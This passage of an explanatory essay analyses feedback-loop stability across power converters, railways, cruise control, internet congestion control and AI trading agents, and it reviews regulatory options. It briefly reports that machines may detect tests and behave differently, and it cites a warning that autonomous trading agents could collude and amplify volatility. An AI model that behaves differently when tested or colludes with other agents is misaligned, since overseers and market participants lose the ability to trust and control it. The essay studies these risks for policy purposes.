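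Most grid codes prescribe how a device must respond over time to a sudden change. In *Next-Generation Grid Codes*, Häberle, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) warn that devices can meet such codes and still destabilize the system. The Nordic rules for frequency reserves, published by Energinet (2022), include stability requirements at each frequency, but Häberle and colleagues object that Nordic proposals of this kind consider only a single device connected to the grid.

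### What the railway standard requires

The European railway standard EN 50388-2, CENELEC's *Fixed installations and rolling stock for railway applications* (2025), includes a true passivity test, but only above a certain limit frequency. It divides the work between the railway and the makers of trains:

- the lowest resonance of the power supply must lie above the limit frequency;
- every train and every converter that feeds the line must be passive at all frequencies above it.

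A resonance is a frequency at which small pushes build up into large swings. The two rules together ensure that every resonance falls at a frequency where all the connected equipment absorbs energy. The maker usually has to measure the equipment's input admittance, which is the current it draws per volt at each frequency, but the standard specifies when a simulation or a declaration of conformity is enough.

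Below the limit frequency, the standard instead requires the maker to show, by simulation, measurement or another validated method, that operation is stable in set scenarios with one or several identical trains at one location. Passing this test does not guarantee that trains from different makers will be stable together.

The standard covers only alternating-current railways and does not apply to trains already in service. CENELEC's member countries had until the end of March 2026 to adopt it and have until March 2028 to withdraw conflicting national standards. A maker may choose another approval process, which an earlier part of the standard describes.

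### A test that keeps designs secret

A strict passivity requirement rules out many good converters. In *Plug-and-Play Stability Certificates Compliant with Black-Box Models of Devices*, Vorobev, Gorbunov and colleagues (2026) found that a common type of grid-forming converter fails the passivity test at low frequencies, however its owner sets its response to frequency and voltage. Their method relaxes the test without requiring anyone to reveal a design.

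A simplified version describes each component by one complex number, its admittance at a given frequency. An oscillation can sustain itself at that frequency only if the admittances of all the converters and wires add up to zero. Suppose a converter has an admittance of −0.1 − i and a wire has 0.2 − i. The converter isn't passive, because the real part of its admittance is negative. Multiplying both numbers by i gives 1 − 0.1i and 1 + 0.2i. Both real parts are now positive, so the admittances of such converters and wires can't add up to zero, however many are connected.

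In the full method, each component has a two-by-two matrix Y, and a shared matrix m takes the place of the multiplier i. A component passes if

mY + (mY)ᴴ

is positive definite at every frequency, where ᴴ means transposing the matrix and reversing the sign of its imaginary parts. Positive definite matrices add up to another positive definite matrix, just as positive real parts add up to a positive number. The matrix m can differ between frequency bands, and a computer search finds it.

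The guarantee rests on a thought experiment in which someone starts with a system that is certain to be stable, such as one with the controls turned off, and gradually turns them up. Before becoming unstable, the system would have to reach a point where an oscillation neither grows nor fades. If every component passes the test at each stage, the system can never reach that point, so it stays stable.

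Vorobev and colleagues propose the following procedure for a new type of device:

1. The grid operator gives the maker the matrix m that works for all existing types of device and line.
2. The maker measures the new device's response at its terminals and checks it with m.
3. If the device passes, its owner can connect it anywhere on the grid.
4. If it fails, the maker adjusts its controls, or the operator looks for a new m that suits every type.

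The operator does not reveal other makers' designs, and the maker does not reveal its own. A grid with 10,000 devices of ten types needs only ten checks. The certificate holds for any grid layout, as long as the ratio of resistance to reactance in the lines stays within a stated range.

Vorobev and colleagues tested the method by placing ten converters at random in a simulated 39-node grid. The droop settings in the table determine how strongly a converter's frequency and voltage respond to changes in load, so they act as gains.

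| Frequency droop and voltage droop | Certified | Stable placements out of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 percent, 1 percent | no | 8 |
| 4 percent, 1 percent | no | 36 |
| 3 percent, 0.5 percent | yes | 200 |
| 2.5 percent, 1 percent | yes | 200 |
| 1 percent, 1.75 percent | yes | 200 |
| Five converters with each of the last two settings | yes | 200 |

The certificate covers all of the more than 20 million possible placements, but only for small disturbances around the operating conditions at which the maker measured the device. Random trials alone could not have shown that every placement is stable. Even if 200 random placements are all stable, up to 1.5 percent of all placements, or about 300,000, could still be unstable (at 95 percent confidence).

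### What a certificate can miss

Some detailed models can't pass a standard passivity test even when the real system is stable. Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Relative-Degree Wall Restricts Passivity-Based Stability Analysis in Inverter-Dominant Grids*, trace this to the stages inside a converter, such as its voltage control, current control and filters. Each stage whose response fades as the frequency rises adds at least a quarter-cycle of lag at very high frequencies. Standard passivity methods and their common extensions can handle a total of two quarter-cycles, but models that include fast electromagnetic effects usually have three or more. Peng and colleagues extend the limit to four by letting the mathematical transformation vary with frequency.

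A pure time delay is worse, because its lag grows without limit as the frequency rises. A device that is otherwise perfectly in step but reacts one millisecond late is a quarter of a cycle behind at 250 hertz and fails the test just above that frequency. Delays cause the same problem for software agents.

Vorobev and colleagues' converter model is also very detailed, yet it passes. This is probably because they measure at the terminals, where a coil dominates the response at high frequencies and adds only a quarter-cycle of lag. Peng and colleagues instead follow the signal through the whole chain of controls. Whether a machine can pass may therefore depend on where the tester draws the machine's boundary.

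Testing only a limited range of frequencies can miss instability. Peng and colleagues compare two systems that are both passive at low frequencies, and one of them is unstable because of its behavior at higher ones. The bands in the three grid documents therefore reduce the risk of oscillation but don't guarantee stability. Huang and colleagues show that stability can be certified if, at every frequency, either all devices meet a passivity condition or all meet a gain condition.

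The state of the grid matters too. Wang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Stability Certificates in IBR-Dominated Grids*, derive a condition in which heavier loading lowers the permitted voltage droop. If the voltages at both ends of each line are equal, the permitted droop is proportional to

1/(1/cos θ − 1),

where θ is the difference in timing between the two ends, expressed as an angle. Raising θ from 10 to 30 degrees almost triples the power on the line and cuts the permitted droop to a tenth. A converter certified on a quiet day may therefore be too reactive on a busy one.

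A certificate's reliability also depends on the model used to derive it. Huang and colleagues simulated a system of three converters, two of which always met a strict stability condition. The system was stable when the third converter also met that condition, but became unstable when the third met only a looser condition, derived from a model that ignored fast changes in the power lines.

Finally, a machine may detect that it is being tested. Groß compares this risk to the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which cars ran more cleanly during official tests than on the road. Fixed test signals are easy to detect, so passing them may be weak evidence of how the machine behaves otherwise.

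### Cars that amplify the car ahead

Adaptive cruise control adjusts a car's speed to keep a chosen distance from the car ahead. A line of cars is string stable if no car amplifies the speed changes of the one in front, so each car's gain (the ratio of its speed change to that of the car ahead) must be at most 1. With a gain of 1.1, a speed change of 1 mile per hour grows to about 2.6 miles per hour after ten cars (1.1¹⁰ ≈ 2.6). Each car responds only to the one ahead, so there is no feedback loop, but drivers at the back may still have to brake hard because of the amplification.

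Suppose each car sets its acceleration to

p × (gap − T × own speed) + q × (speed of the car ahead − own speed),

where T is the desired gap in seconds, and p and q are the strengths of the two reactions. If the car reacts instantly, comparing its speed swings with those of the car ahead at every frequency shows that it is string stable exactly when

2qT + pT² ≥ 2.

With p = 0.1 and q = 0.5, the gap has to be at least 1.7 seconds:

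| Gap | Largest gain per car | Amplification after ten cars |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 seconds | 1.10 | 2.5 |
| 1.2 seconds | 1.03 | 1.4 |
| 1.8 seconds | 1.00 | 1.0 |

George Gunter and colleagues tested seven 2018 car models from two manufacturers over more than 1,200 miles. They had no access to the software, so they fitted a simple mathematical model to each car's measured responses and found that all seven were string unstable. In 2021 Biagio Ciuffo and colleagues also found string instability in a test with ten commercially available cars.

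Drivers could buy these cars legally, so approval rules at the time evidently did not ensure string stability. United Nations rules for automated lane keeping set minimum following distances, but a minimum distance alone doesn't limit a car's gain. It is unclear whether any rule in force today requires string stability of ordinary cruise control.

The condition is easy to state and to test from outside the car, but makers have little reason to meet it. The driver of an amplifying car notices nothing, while the drivers behind suffer the effects. Close following may even be a selling point if it keeps other drivers from cutting in.

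Not every car has to comply. If nine cars have a gain of 1.1 and a tenth has a gain of 0.4 at the same frequency, the ten together have a gain of 0.94. In 2018 Raphael Stern and colleagues reported that one automated car could calm the stop-and-go waves among about twenty human drivers on a circular track, where the cars do form a feedback loop.

### Internet senders that adapt to their own delay

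A computer sending a file over the internet has no direct information about the capacity of the links or how many other computers are using them. If they all send too fast, queues overflow, data is lost, and the senders fill the network by resending it. In October 1986, such a collapse cut the data rate between two sites in Berkeley, 400 yards apart, from 32,000 bits per second to 40. In 1988, Van Jacobson published a remedy in which each sender speeds up gradually and slows down sharply when data goes missing.

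Fernando Paganini, John Doyle and Steven Low showed in 2001 how senders could stay stable with very little knowledge of the network. Consider one congested link with capacity c, and let y be the total rate at which data arrive. If p is the time that data wait in the queue, then

dp/dt = (y − c)/c.

Each sender can measure its own round-trip delay τ, the time between sending data and receiving a confirmation. When the wait exceeds its usual level by a small amount x, the sender cuts its sending rate by the fraction αx/τ, where α is a constant shared by all senders. With α = 1, a sender with a delay of 20 milliseconds slows by 5 percent for each extra millisecond of waiting, and one with a delay of 200 milliseconds slows by 0.5 percent.

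If all senders have the same delay, their combined reaction gives

dx/dt = −(α/τ) × x(t − τ).

This is the same equation as for the delayed value traders, with total strength K = α/τ and delay D = τ. The market was stable if K × D was below π/2, so the link is stable if α is below π/2. The capacity, the delay and the number of senders cancel out. Paganini and colleagues proved the same limit for small disturbances in networks with many links and different delays, provided each sender also divides its reaction by an upper bound on the number of congested links on its route.

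Ordinary senders follow this principle only roughly, by adjusting their rates about once per round trip. Low and colleagues showed in 2002 that these rates can start to oscillate as links become faster or delays longer.

Senders with other rules joined the network without causing another general collapse, but they divided its capacity unequally. Senders that slow down when queues lengthen get less capacity than those that wait until data go missing. In 2016 Google introduced BBR, a method that estimates how fast a route can carry data. Ranysha Ware and colleagues found in 2019 that a single BBR sender could take about 40 percent of a link against as many as 16 senders that reacted to losses. With 17 senders, an equal share would have been about 6 percent.

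The Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes the internet's technical standards, issues guidance on new methods of managing congestion, but a company that controls its own servers and apps can introduce a method without permission. Preventing congestion therefore depends partly on senders' self-interest, because a sender that transmits more than a link can carry also loses its own data.

### Which of these safeguards AI agents have

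| Safeguard | Converters and trains | Cars | Internet senders | AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed interface | electrical terminals | speed and distance | data packets and confirmations | yes for orders and prices, no for free text |
| Signal with a common unit | volts and amperes | meters and seconds | waiting time or lost data | money for trades and prices, none for text |
| Test before connection | on railways and some grids | possible, but apparently not required | voluntary | possible in part, but cannot establish the worst case |
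| Someone able to refuse | grid or railway operator | vehicle regulator | nobody, for most senders | an exchange or marketplace, but nobody when agents message each other directly |

Trading and pricing agents are most like the converters, because they act through a fixed interface and the exchange or marketplace can exclude them. But their incentives are more like carmakers', because amplifying others' moves can be profitable, as it was for Hansen and Lee's agents that copied the crowd.

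AI agents also change more often than most machines. Fingrid's codes apply to an existing plant again if its technical characteristics change, and the railway standard has a section on issues that arise during a train's lifetime. But the owner of an AI agent may not know that the model provider has changed anything.

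## Can the conditions be imposed on AI agents in deployment?

The conditions can be imposed only in part. Firms, exchanges and online marketplaces can already cap what an agent does and stop it when something goes wrong, but most of these measures limit the damage without changing the loop gain. Some other measures lower it, and an exchange or marketplace could impose several of them. But nobody has both the data and the authority to keep the combined loop gain of many firms' agents below 1, and the main trading rules in Europe and the United States don't require anyone to.

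### Which measures lower loop gain?

| Measure | Does it lower loop gain? | Who could apply it |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on prices, positions or spending | no, growth continues up to the cap | deploying firm, exchange or marketplace |
| Rate limit or smoothing | only for fast swings | deploying firm, exchange or marketplace |
| Varied thresholds and timing | yes, for small disturbances | model developer through default settings, deploying firm |
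| Limit on turns | no, it ends the exchange after a set number | deploying firm, maker of the agent software |
| Loop detection | yes, to zero once it cuts a link | whoever carries the messages |
| Circuit breaker | yes, to zero, but only during the pause | exchange or marketplace |

A regulator could require any of these, and only a regulator could make rival exchanges pause together. A model developer can weaken the reactions of every agent built on its model at once, but it doesn't know how far those agents' trades move prices, so it can't tell how much to weaken them.

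Caps can do harm if they also bind the agents that steady the system. Suppose that for each dollar of overpricing, four value traders each sell 1 unit a minute and ten momentum traders each buy 0.3. As before, each unit moves the price by one dollar. The value traders together sell 4 units for every 3 the momentum traders buy, so the price returns to its fair level from any starting point. Now the exchange caps every trader at 1 unit a minute. The value traders reach the cap when the price is $1 too high and can sell no more than 4 units a minute in total. Once the price is more than $1.33 too high, the momentum traders buy more than that and the mispricing grows. It eventually grows by $6 a minute, when the momentum traders reach the cap too and buy 10 units a minute.

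Smoothing makes an agent respond to a running average instead of the latest value. This weakens its response to fast swings, but it still responds fully to a change that lasts long enough. If bordeebook had moved only a tenth of the way to its target price each day, the two booksellers' prices would have risen by 2.7 percent a day instead of 27, doubling every 26 days instead of every three. That would have left far more time for someone to notice.

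Smoothing can destabilize an opposing loop, because an average always lags behind the latest value. The market with ten value traders and no momentum traders settled as long as the traders reacted within 31 seconds. If they respond to a price smoothed over about a minute, that limit falls to 21 seconds. Slowing only the momentum traders would avoid this problem, but a speed limit on an exchange normally applies to everyone.

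Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim proposed a uniform limit of this kind in 2015. They wanted exchanges to end traders' race to be fastest by replacing continuous trading with auctions held, for example, every tenth of a second. The auctions would also limit any loop through the exchange's prices to ten trips around it a second. At that speed, the 51 trips that raised the booksellers' price to $23.7 million would still take only about five seconds.

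Giving agents different selling thresholds cut losses by about half in Kohli's simulation. A simple calculation shows that, to keep the selling from spreading to every agent, the thresholds must cover a wider range than the total price fall the agents could cause. Suppose 100 agents will each sell once the price has fallen by a certain amount, and each sale lowers the price by 0.04 percentage points, so together they can lower it by 4 points. If their thresholds are spread evenly over 10 points, each 1-point fall triggers ten agents, who lower the price by another 0.4 points, so the loop gain is 0.4. If the thresholds are spread over only 2 points, the loop gain is 2, and all 100 agents end up selling.

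Competition gives firms a reason to abandon random settings. A firm that expects others to sell at a loss of 15 percent does better to sell at 14 percent, before they do. Random settings are more likely to last where a software vendor or model developer chooses them and its customers don't change them.

### Cutting loops between agents that exchange messages

Email offers a precedent for cutting loops between programs with different owners. Two programs that reply automatically can answer each other forever. In 2004 the Internet Engineering Task Force recommended that such programs label their replies and not answer labeled messages. If both programs comply, the loop gain is zero regardless of what they write.

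AI agents can't simply refuse to answer other agents, because answering them is often their job. Their messages could instead carry a counter, as internet packets do. Each router lowers a packet's counter and discards the packet when the counter reaches zero. A counter limits how long a chain of replies can get but not how many chains there are. If every message triggers two more, a limit of five steps allows 63 messages in all, and a limit of 20 allows about two million. Limiting the total number of messages in the conversation would also limit the number of chains.

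Both devices are easy to add inside one firm. Between firms, a counter works only if each agent copies the count onto every message that results from one it received. An agent that summarizes a message and starts a new conversation with a third party resets the count, often for good reasons. Neither device checks the content of messages, so a false claim can still travel as far as the limit allows unless something like the claim tracking that Xie and colleagues tested blocks it.

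### When a pause speeds up the fall

A circuit breaker pauses trading but doesn't change the agents' rules. The five-second pause in May 2010 worked because buyers came back. Traders may also change their behavior before a pause if they can see it coming.

China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker at the start of 2016. A move of 5 percent in an index of 300 large companies halted trading for 15 minutes, and a move of 7 percent closed the market for the day. On 4 January, the first trading day, the index fell through both thresholds. It did so again on 7 January, and the market closed less than half an hour after opening. The regulator suspended the rule that evening. It said the circuit breaker had not been the main cause of the fall but had a "magnet effect", in which investors rushed to sell as the index approached the threshold.

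Fear of being locked in makes sellers react more strongly near the threshold, which raises the loop gain. With a normal loop gain of 0.5, a lasting push doubles in size. If the rush to get out raises the gain to 0.8, the same push grows fivefold, which makes the halt more likely.

Two days of trading are weak evidence for this. Investors were also worried about a weakening currency and the approaching end of a ban on sales by large shareholders. Shanghai's main index lost more than a fifth of its value that January, although the circuit breaker was in place only during the first week.

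Evidence from other markets is mixed. Hui Chen, Anton Petukhov, Jiang Wang and Hao Xing showed in a model that a market-wide halt can make prices more volatile near the threshold and raise the chance of reaching it. In Taiwan, David Cho and colleagues found in 2003 that share prices rose faster as they approached the daily upper limit, but found only weak evidence that they fell faster near the lower one. David Abad and Roberto Pascual found no such magnet effect in Spain, where reaching a limit leads to a short auction. In the United States, the market-wide circuit breaker halted share trading on four days in March 2020, and an industry working group concluded that the halts had calmed the market.

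The length of the halt may explain part of the difference. Chinese investors who failed to sell before the 7 percent threshold had to wait until the next day, while American investors had to wait 15 minutes and Spanish investors about five. The Chinese thresholds were also close together, and falls of more than 5 percent had been common the previous summer, while the S&P 500 had not closed down 7 percent since 2008.

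Pausing only part of a system can disable the agents that stabilize it. On 24 August 2015, American exchanges paused trading 1,278 times across 471 shares and funds. Traders who normally keep a fund's price in line with the value of the shares it owns couldn't do so while trading in the fund or some of those shares was paused, and some funds traded far below the value of their holdings.

The rush to sell before a trading halt could be stronger or weaker among AI agents. The thresholds that trigger a halt are public, so an agent that reads the exchange's rules can plan around them as well as any professional can. Nobody has tested whether language-model traders sell early when they expect a halt.

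### Why no firm sees the whole gain matrix

The spectral radius depends on how every agent reacts to every other, but a firm that runs one agent can at best measure that agent's row of the gain matrix, which holds its own reactions to the others. With three firms, that row contains two of the six off-diagonal entries. With 50 firms, it contains 49 of 2,450, or 2 percent.

Firms want to keep their strategies secret, and they may also have a legal reason not to pool what they know. For example, two competing sellers who exchanged their bots' pricing rules might break competition law.

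Exchanges see more, but each sees only its own market. After the 2010 crash, the SEC ordered the creation of the Consolidated Audit Trail, a database that lets US regulators track orders for shares and options across exchanges. It does not cover futures, where that crash began. European rules require firms to record which algorithm made a trading decision, but each firm chooses its own codes, so two firms whose agents run on the same language model appear in the records as two unrelated algorithms.

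### Who pays for a stronger reaction?

Even a firm that knew the whole matrix would have little reason to hold back. Adding 0.1 to the loop gain raises the amplification from 2 to 2.5 if the gain was 0.5, but from 5 to 10 if it was 0.8. The second increase doubles the effect of every outside disturbance on everyone in the market. A firm that does 2 percent of the trading bears roughly 2 percent of that cost but keeps all the profit from reacting faster or more strongly.

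A small model shows where this leads. Suppose N identical firms each choose how much loop gain gᵢ to add, and the total is k. Each firm earns b for every unit of gain it adds. Amplification costs the firms c/(1 − k) in total, which they share equally. One firm's profit is then

b·gᵢ − (c/N)/(1 − k).

Each firm adds gain until a further increase would cost it as much as it earns, which happens when (1 − k)² = c/(N·b). If the firms decided together, they would count the whole cost and stop at (1 − k)² = c/b. Deciding separately therefore leaves them with a safety margin, 1 − k, that is smaller than the best one for the group by a factor of √N.

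| Number of firms deciding separately | Loop gain | Amplification |
|---|---|---|
| 1, or any number deciding together | 0.5 | 2 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 4 |
| 25 | 0.9 | 10 |
| 100 | 0.95 | 20 |

The table assumes that a loop gain k of 0.5 would be best for the group. In the model, the firms never push k to 1, because they know its value exactly and the cost rises without limit as k approaches 1. Real firms have only rough estimates, and at 0.95 an error of 0.05 is enough to cause a runaway. The model also leaves out customers and savers, whose losses no firm counts.

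A fee could correct the incentive if it charged each firm for the amplification it imposes on others. European exchanges may already charge more for cancelled orders, but that fee depends on the number of messages, so it falls equally on a trader that steadies the price and one that destabilizes it.

### Sharing out a total limit

A fixed limit on each agent's contribution does not cap total loop gain when new agents can enter freely. Suppose an exchange caps total loop gain at 0.8, and eight firms' agents each contribute 0.1. If two more firms arrive with agents of the same kind, the total reaches 1. To get back to 0.8, all ten must cut their contribution to 0.08, so the original eight firms have to adjust agents that met the limit when they were admitted.

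The internet's senders avoided this problem because each one adjusted in proportion to its own sending rate, so their combined response didn't depend on how many there were. An exchange could similarly allow each firm a share of the 0.8 equal to its share of trading. A newcomer that takes business from other firms would then add no more loop gain than they gave up. The rule would also be harder to evade than a fixed limit per account. Under a limit of 0.1 per account, a firm could contribute 0.3 by opening three accounts, but splitting its trades among them wouldn't change its share of trading.

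The measure used to set an allowance matters. The selling program of May 2010 tied its pace to the previous minute's volume, which created its own feedback loop. An allowance based on last month's average volume would change too slowly to create such a loop.

Treating every reaction as a danger would also be wasteful, because value traders offset momentum traders in the passivity sum. An exchange could copy that sum by giving credits to firms that reliably trade against mispricing and requiring other firms to buy those credits before they follow trends. The credits would be useful only if the stabilizing firms kept trading during a crisis. European law already requires algorithmic market makers to post buy and sell offers for at least half the trading day, but it excuses them in exceptional circumstances, including some episodes of extreme volatility.

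Imposing these conditions requires a gatekeeper, and agents that message each other directly have none. Online marketplaces can suspend sellers, but they constantly admit new ones and earn fees from them.

### What existing rules test

Under the market access rule the SEC adopted in 2010, a broker that gives customers or its own programs access to an exchange must have automatic controls that block orders above preset credit or capital limits and orders whose price or size looks like a mistake. The broker must control these checks itself, and its chief executive must certify them every year.

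The rule targets failures inside one firm, such as the one at Knight Capital on 1 August 2012, when faulty software sent millions of orders in about 45 minutes and lost the firm more than $460 million. A year later, the SEC fined Knight $12 million in its first case under the rule. Orders from a feedback loop between correctly working programs can pass the rule's checks, because each order may be of normal size, close to the latest price and within its owner's limits.

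The European Union's standard for firms that trade by algorithm, RTS 6, goes further. Since 2018, it has required a firm to test, before using an algorithm or a substantial update, that it behaves as intended, keeps working in stressed markets and does not contribute to disorderly trading. The firm must also be able to cancel all its orders at once, and its monitoring must raise an alert within five seconds of a problem. A firm that buys its software remains fully responsible for it, presumably even if the software is a language model that the provider changes without notice.

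Of these rules, RTS 6 comes closest to testing interaction, but its specific tests don't measure loop gain. Every year, for example, a firm must check that its systems can handle twice the highest number of messages and twice the highest trading volume of the past six months. This shows whether the systems can cope with a busy market, but not how the market would respond to them. If a firm replays recorded prices, the prices don't react to its orders, so the test leaves out the feedback.

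A companion standard requires exchanges to offer members a realistic test environment that includes disorderly conditions. Neither standard requires other firms' algorithms to take part.

American exchanges also set price bands for individual shares, based on each share's average price over the previous five minutes. For most large companies the band is 5 percent either way. If the price stays at the edge for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes. The band catches sudden jumps, but it moves with the price, so a share that fell steadily by 1 percent a minute would stay inside it and lose 26 percent in half an hour.

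The EU AI Act does not require a developer to test how its system interacts with other firms' systems before release, although several provisions come close. Its strictest duties apply to a list of high-risk uses that includes credit scoring and the pricing of life and health insurance for individuals, but not securities trading or retail pricing. Systems on the list must be as resilient as possible to errors that arise from interaction with people or other systems. After release, the provider must also analyze the system's interaction with other AI systems where relevant. The Act's provision on feedback loops covers only systems that keep learning from their own biased outputs.

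Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have a separate duty to assess and reduce systemic risks. That duty could cover instability among agents, but the Act doesn't mention this instability or set a test for it.

### What the Bank of England is considering

Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, warned in the June 2026 speech *Agents of change* that trading agents could amplify volatility under stress if they respond alike to the same triggers (Breeden, 2026). The options Breeden set out include guardrails like circuit breakers or kill switches, which could limit or stop trading across a whole market, and writing public policy aims into the agents' objectives. Breeden also doubted that a person could realistically check every action, and said that existing frameworks "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents".

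A market-wide kill switch belongs with the measures that limit damage, and it could cause the same rush as China's circuit breaker. Changing the objective could lower the loop gain itself. Suppose an agent with an expected profit of v per unit chooses its order size q to maximize

vq − aq²,

where aq² is what its own market impact costs it. The best order is v/(2a). If the objective counts an equal cost to everyone else, the penalty becomes 2aq² and the best order is half as large, so the agent's gain is halved too. The firm still earns three-quarters of its previous profit, because the units it gives up were the least profitable. Trimming the order by 10 percent would cost only 1 percent of the profit.

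That costs each firm a little, so each would still prefer that only its rivals did it. The penalty would also weaken value traders as much as momentum traders. A better penalty would apply only to orders that push the price further from its fair level, but the regulator and the firms would have to accept the same estimate of that level.

Two years earlier, Jonathan Hall, an outside member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, asked in *Monsters in the deep?* (Hall, 2024) how firms' use of AI models could threaten financial stability. According to Kitco (2024), Hall argued that traders should test such models extensively against each other before using them, and make them comply with the spirit of regulation as well as the letter. RTS 6 leaves out testing models against each other. These tests would have to involve whole groups of agents, since in the three-agent example every pair passed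 but the group was unstable. The firms would also need a neutral host, such as an exchange, to run the tests without revealing anyone's strategy.

Hall gave a broader warning on 11 November 2026 in "Principals and Agents", a talk to quantitative traders and researchers listed among the Bank of England's *Speeches*. According to *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026), Hall said that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of buy and sell offers. A loss of those offers would raise loop gain even if no agent reacted more strongly, as probably happened in May 2010.

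The Bank of England is also building a simulated market with the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) and Germany's Bundesbank, in which language-model agents manage portfolios. BIS's *Project Logos* (2026) says the experiments will compare these agents' decisions with those of agents that follow fixed rules, focusing on what makes the agents' choices more or less alike. A poster for the project adds two aims directly related to feedback. The project will examine amplification under stress and test ways of shaping the agents' behavior.

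The project has no published results yet. BIS listed it as ongoing in June 2026, with a proof of concept and a report to come. In late November, Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) still described it as current work.

Breeden suggested building on the Bank's earlier stress exercises, in which financial firms respond over several rounds as they learn what others have done. An exercise with too few rounds can underestimate the amplification. At a loop gain of 0.8, a push of 1 eventually grows to 5, but after two rounds of reactions it has reached only 2.44, about half its final size.

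### The case against new rules

The simplest objection is that the problem does not yet exist. Hall told the British Parliament's Treasury Committee in October 2025 that the Bank of England saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets, according to Commons in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*. If the Bank saw a concern, it would tend to raise it first with the firms and then with regulators. Breeden said in June 2026 that trading firms still used autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk tasks such as research. In November the Financial Policy Committee again judged that the use of agents in systemically important functions was limited, Business Quarter reports.

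In a survey that the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority published in October 2026, 80 percent of the financial firms that answered in full used agents to support decisions that people controlled, 46 percent had agents that could act within set restrictions, 22 percent had agents with conditional autonomy and 2 percent had agents with broad autonomy. These figures are shares of firms using agents for any purpose, and don't measure how much trading the agents do.

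Existing law may also be enough if supervisors apply it firmly. RTS 6 covers an algorithm whether it is a one-line formula or a language model. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* report of April 2025 said that firms' own risk management and the supervision of individual firms could help to contain the risks of AI, including agents, in banks' and insurers' core decisions. The Academy of Social Sciences' *Exploring the impact of AI in the financial sector* reports Hall's view that rules for human traders already exist and the task is to apply them successfully to AI agents. This view is persuasive for offenses such as market manipulation, where one trader does something wrong, but weaker for feedback loops, which can arise even when every agent complies with every rule.

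A limit on gain could also make markets worse. Many stable loops fail the small-gain condition, and in Ross and colleagues' simulated market, the agents that reacted most strongly to mispricing kept the price closest to fair value. Weakening them would have made prices less accurate under the experiment's conditions. Testers can't establish an agent's largest possible gain, so a legal limit would have to use a number that depends on the test situations chosen, and firms would soon learn which situations to prepare for. Even a simple rule may have to be withdrawn within days, as China's circuit breaker was.

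However, AI may change faster than regulators can respond. The Treasury Committee accused the Bank of England of a "wait-and-see" approach. *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (Insurance Journal, 2026) reports that the Bank rejected the charge and pointed to its scenario analysis and simulations. But in its reply to the committee, the Bank said it expected the risks to increase, "potentially rapidly", as firms deploy more advanced AI. Nikhil Rathi, the head of the Financial Conduct Authority, conceded in *Rethinking regulation for the age of AI* (Rathi, 2026) that AI is evolving faster than traditional regulation. The European standards for algorithmic trading took effect more than seven years after the 2010 flash crash.

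The objections are much stronger against a numerical limit on gain than against record-keeping rules. An exchange could require firms to mark orders that an AI agent decided on and to name the underlying model. This would not restrict anyone's trading, and Europe already has most of the necessary systems, because firms there attach a code identifying the algorithm. A regulator could then see how much of a market's trading comes from agents on the same model, and whether those agents sell at the same moment, before deciding whether to limit anything.
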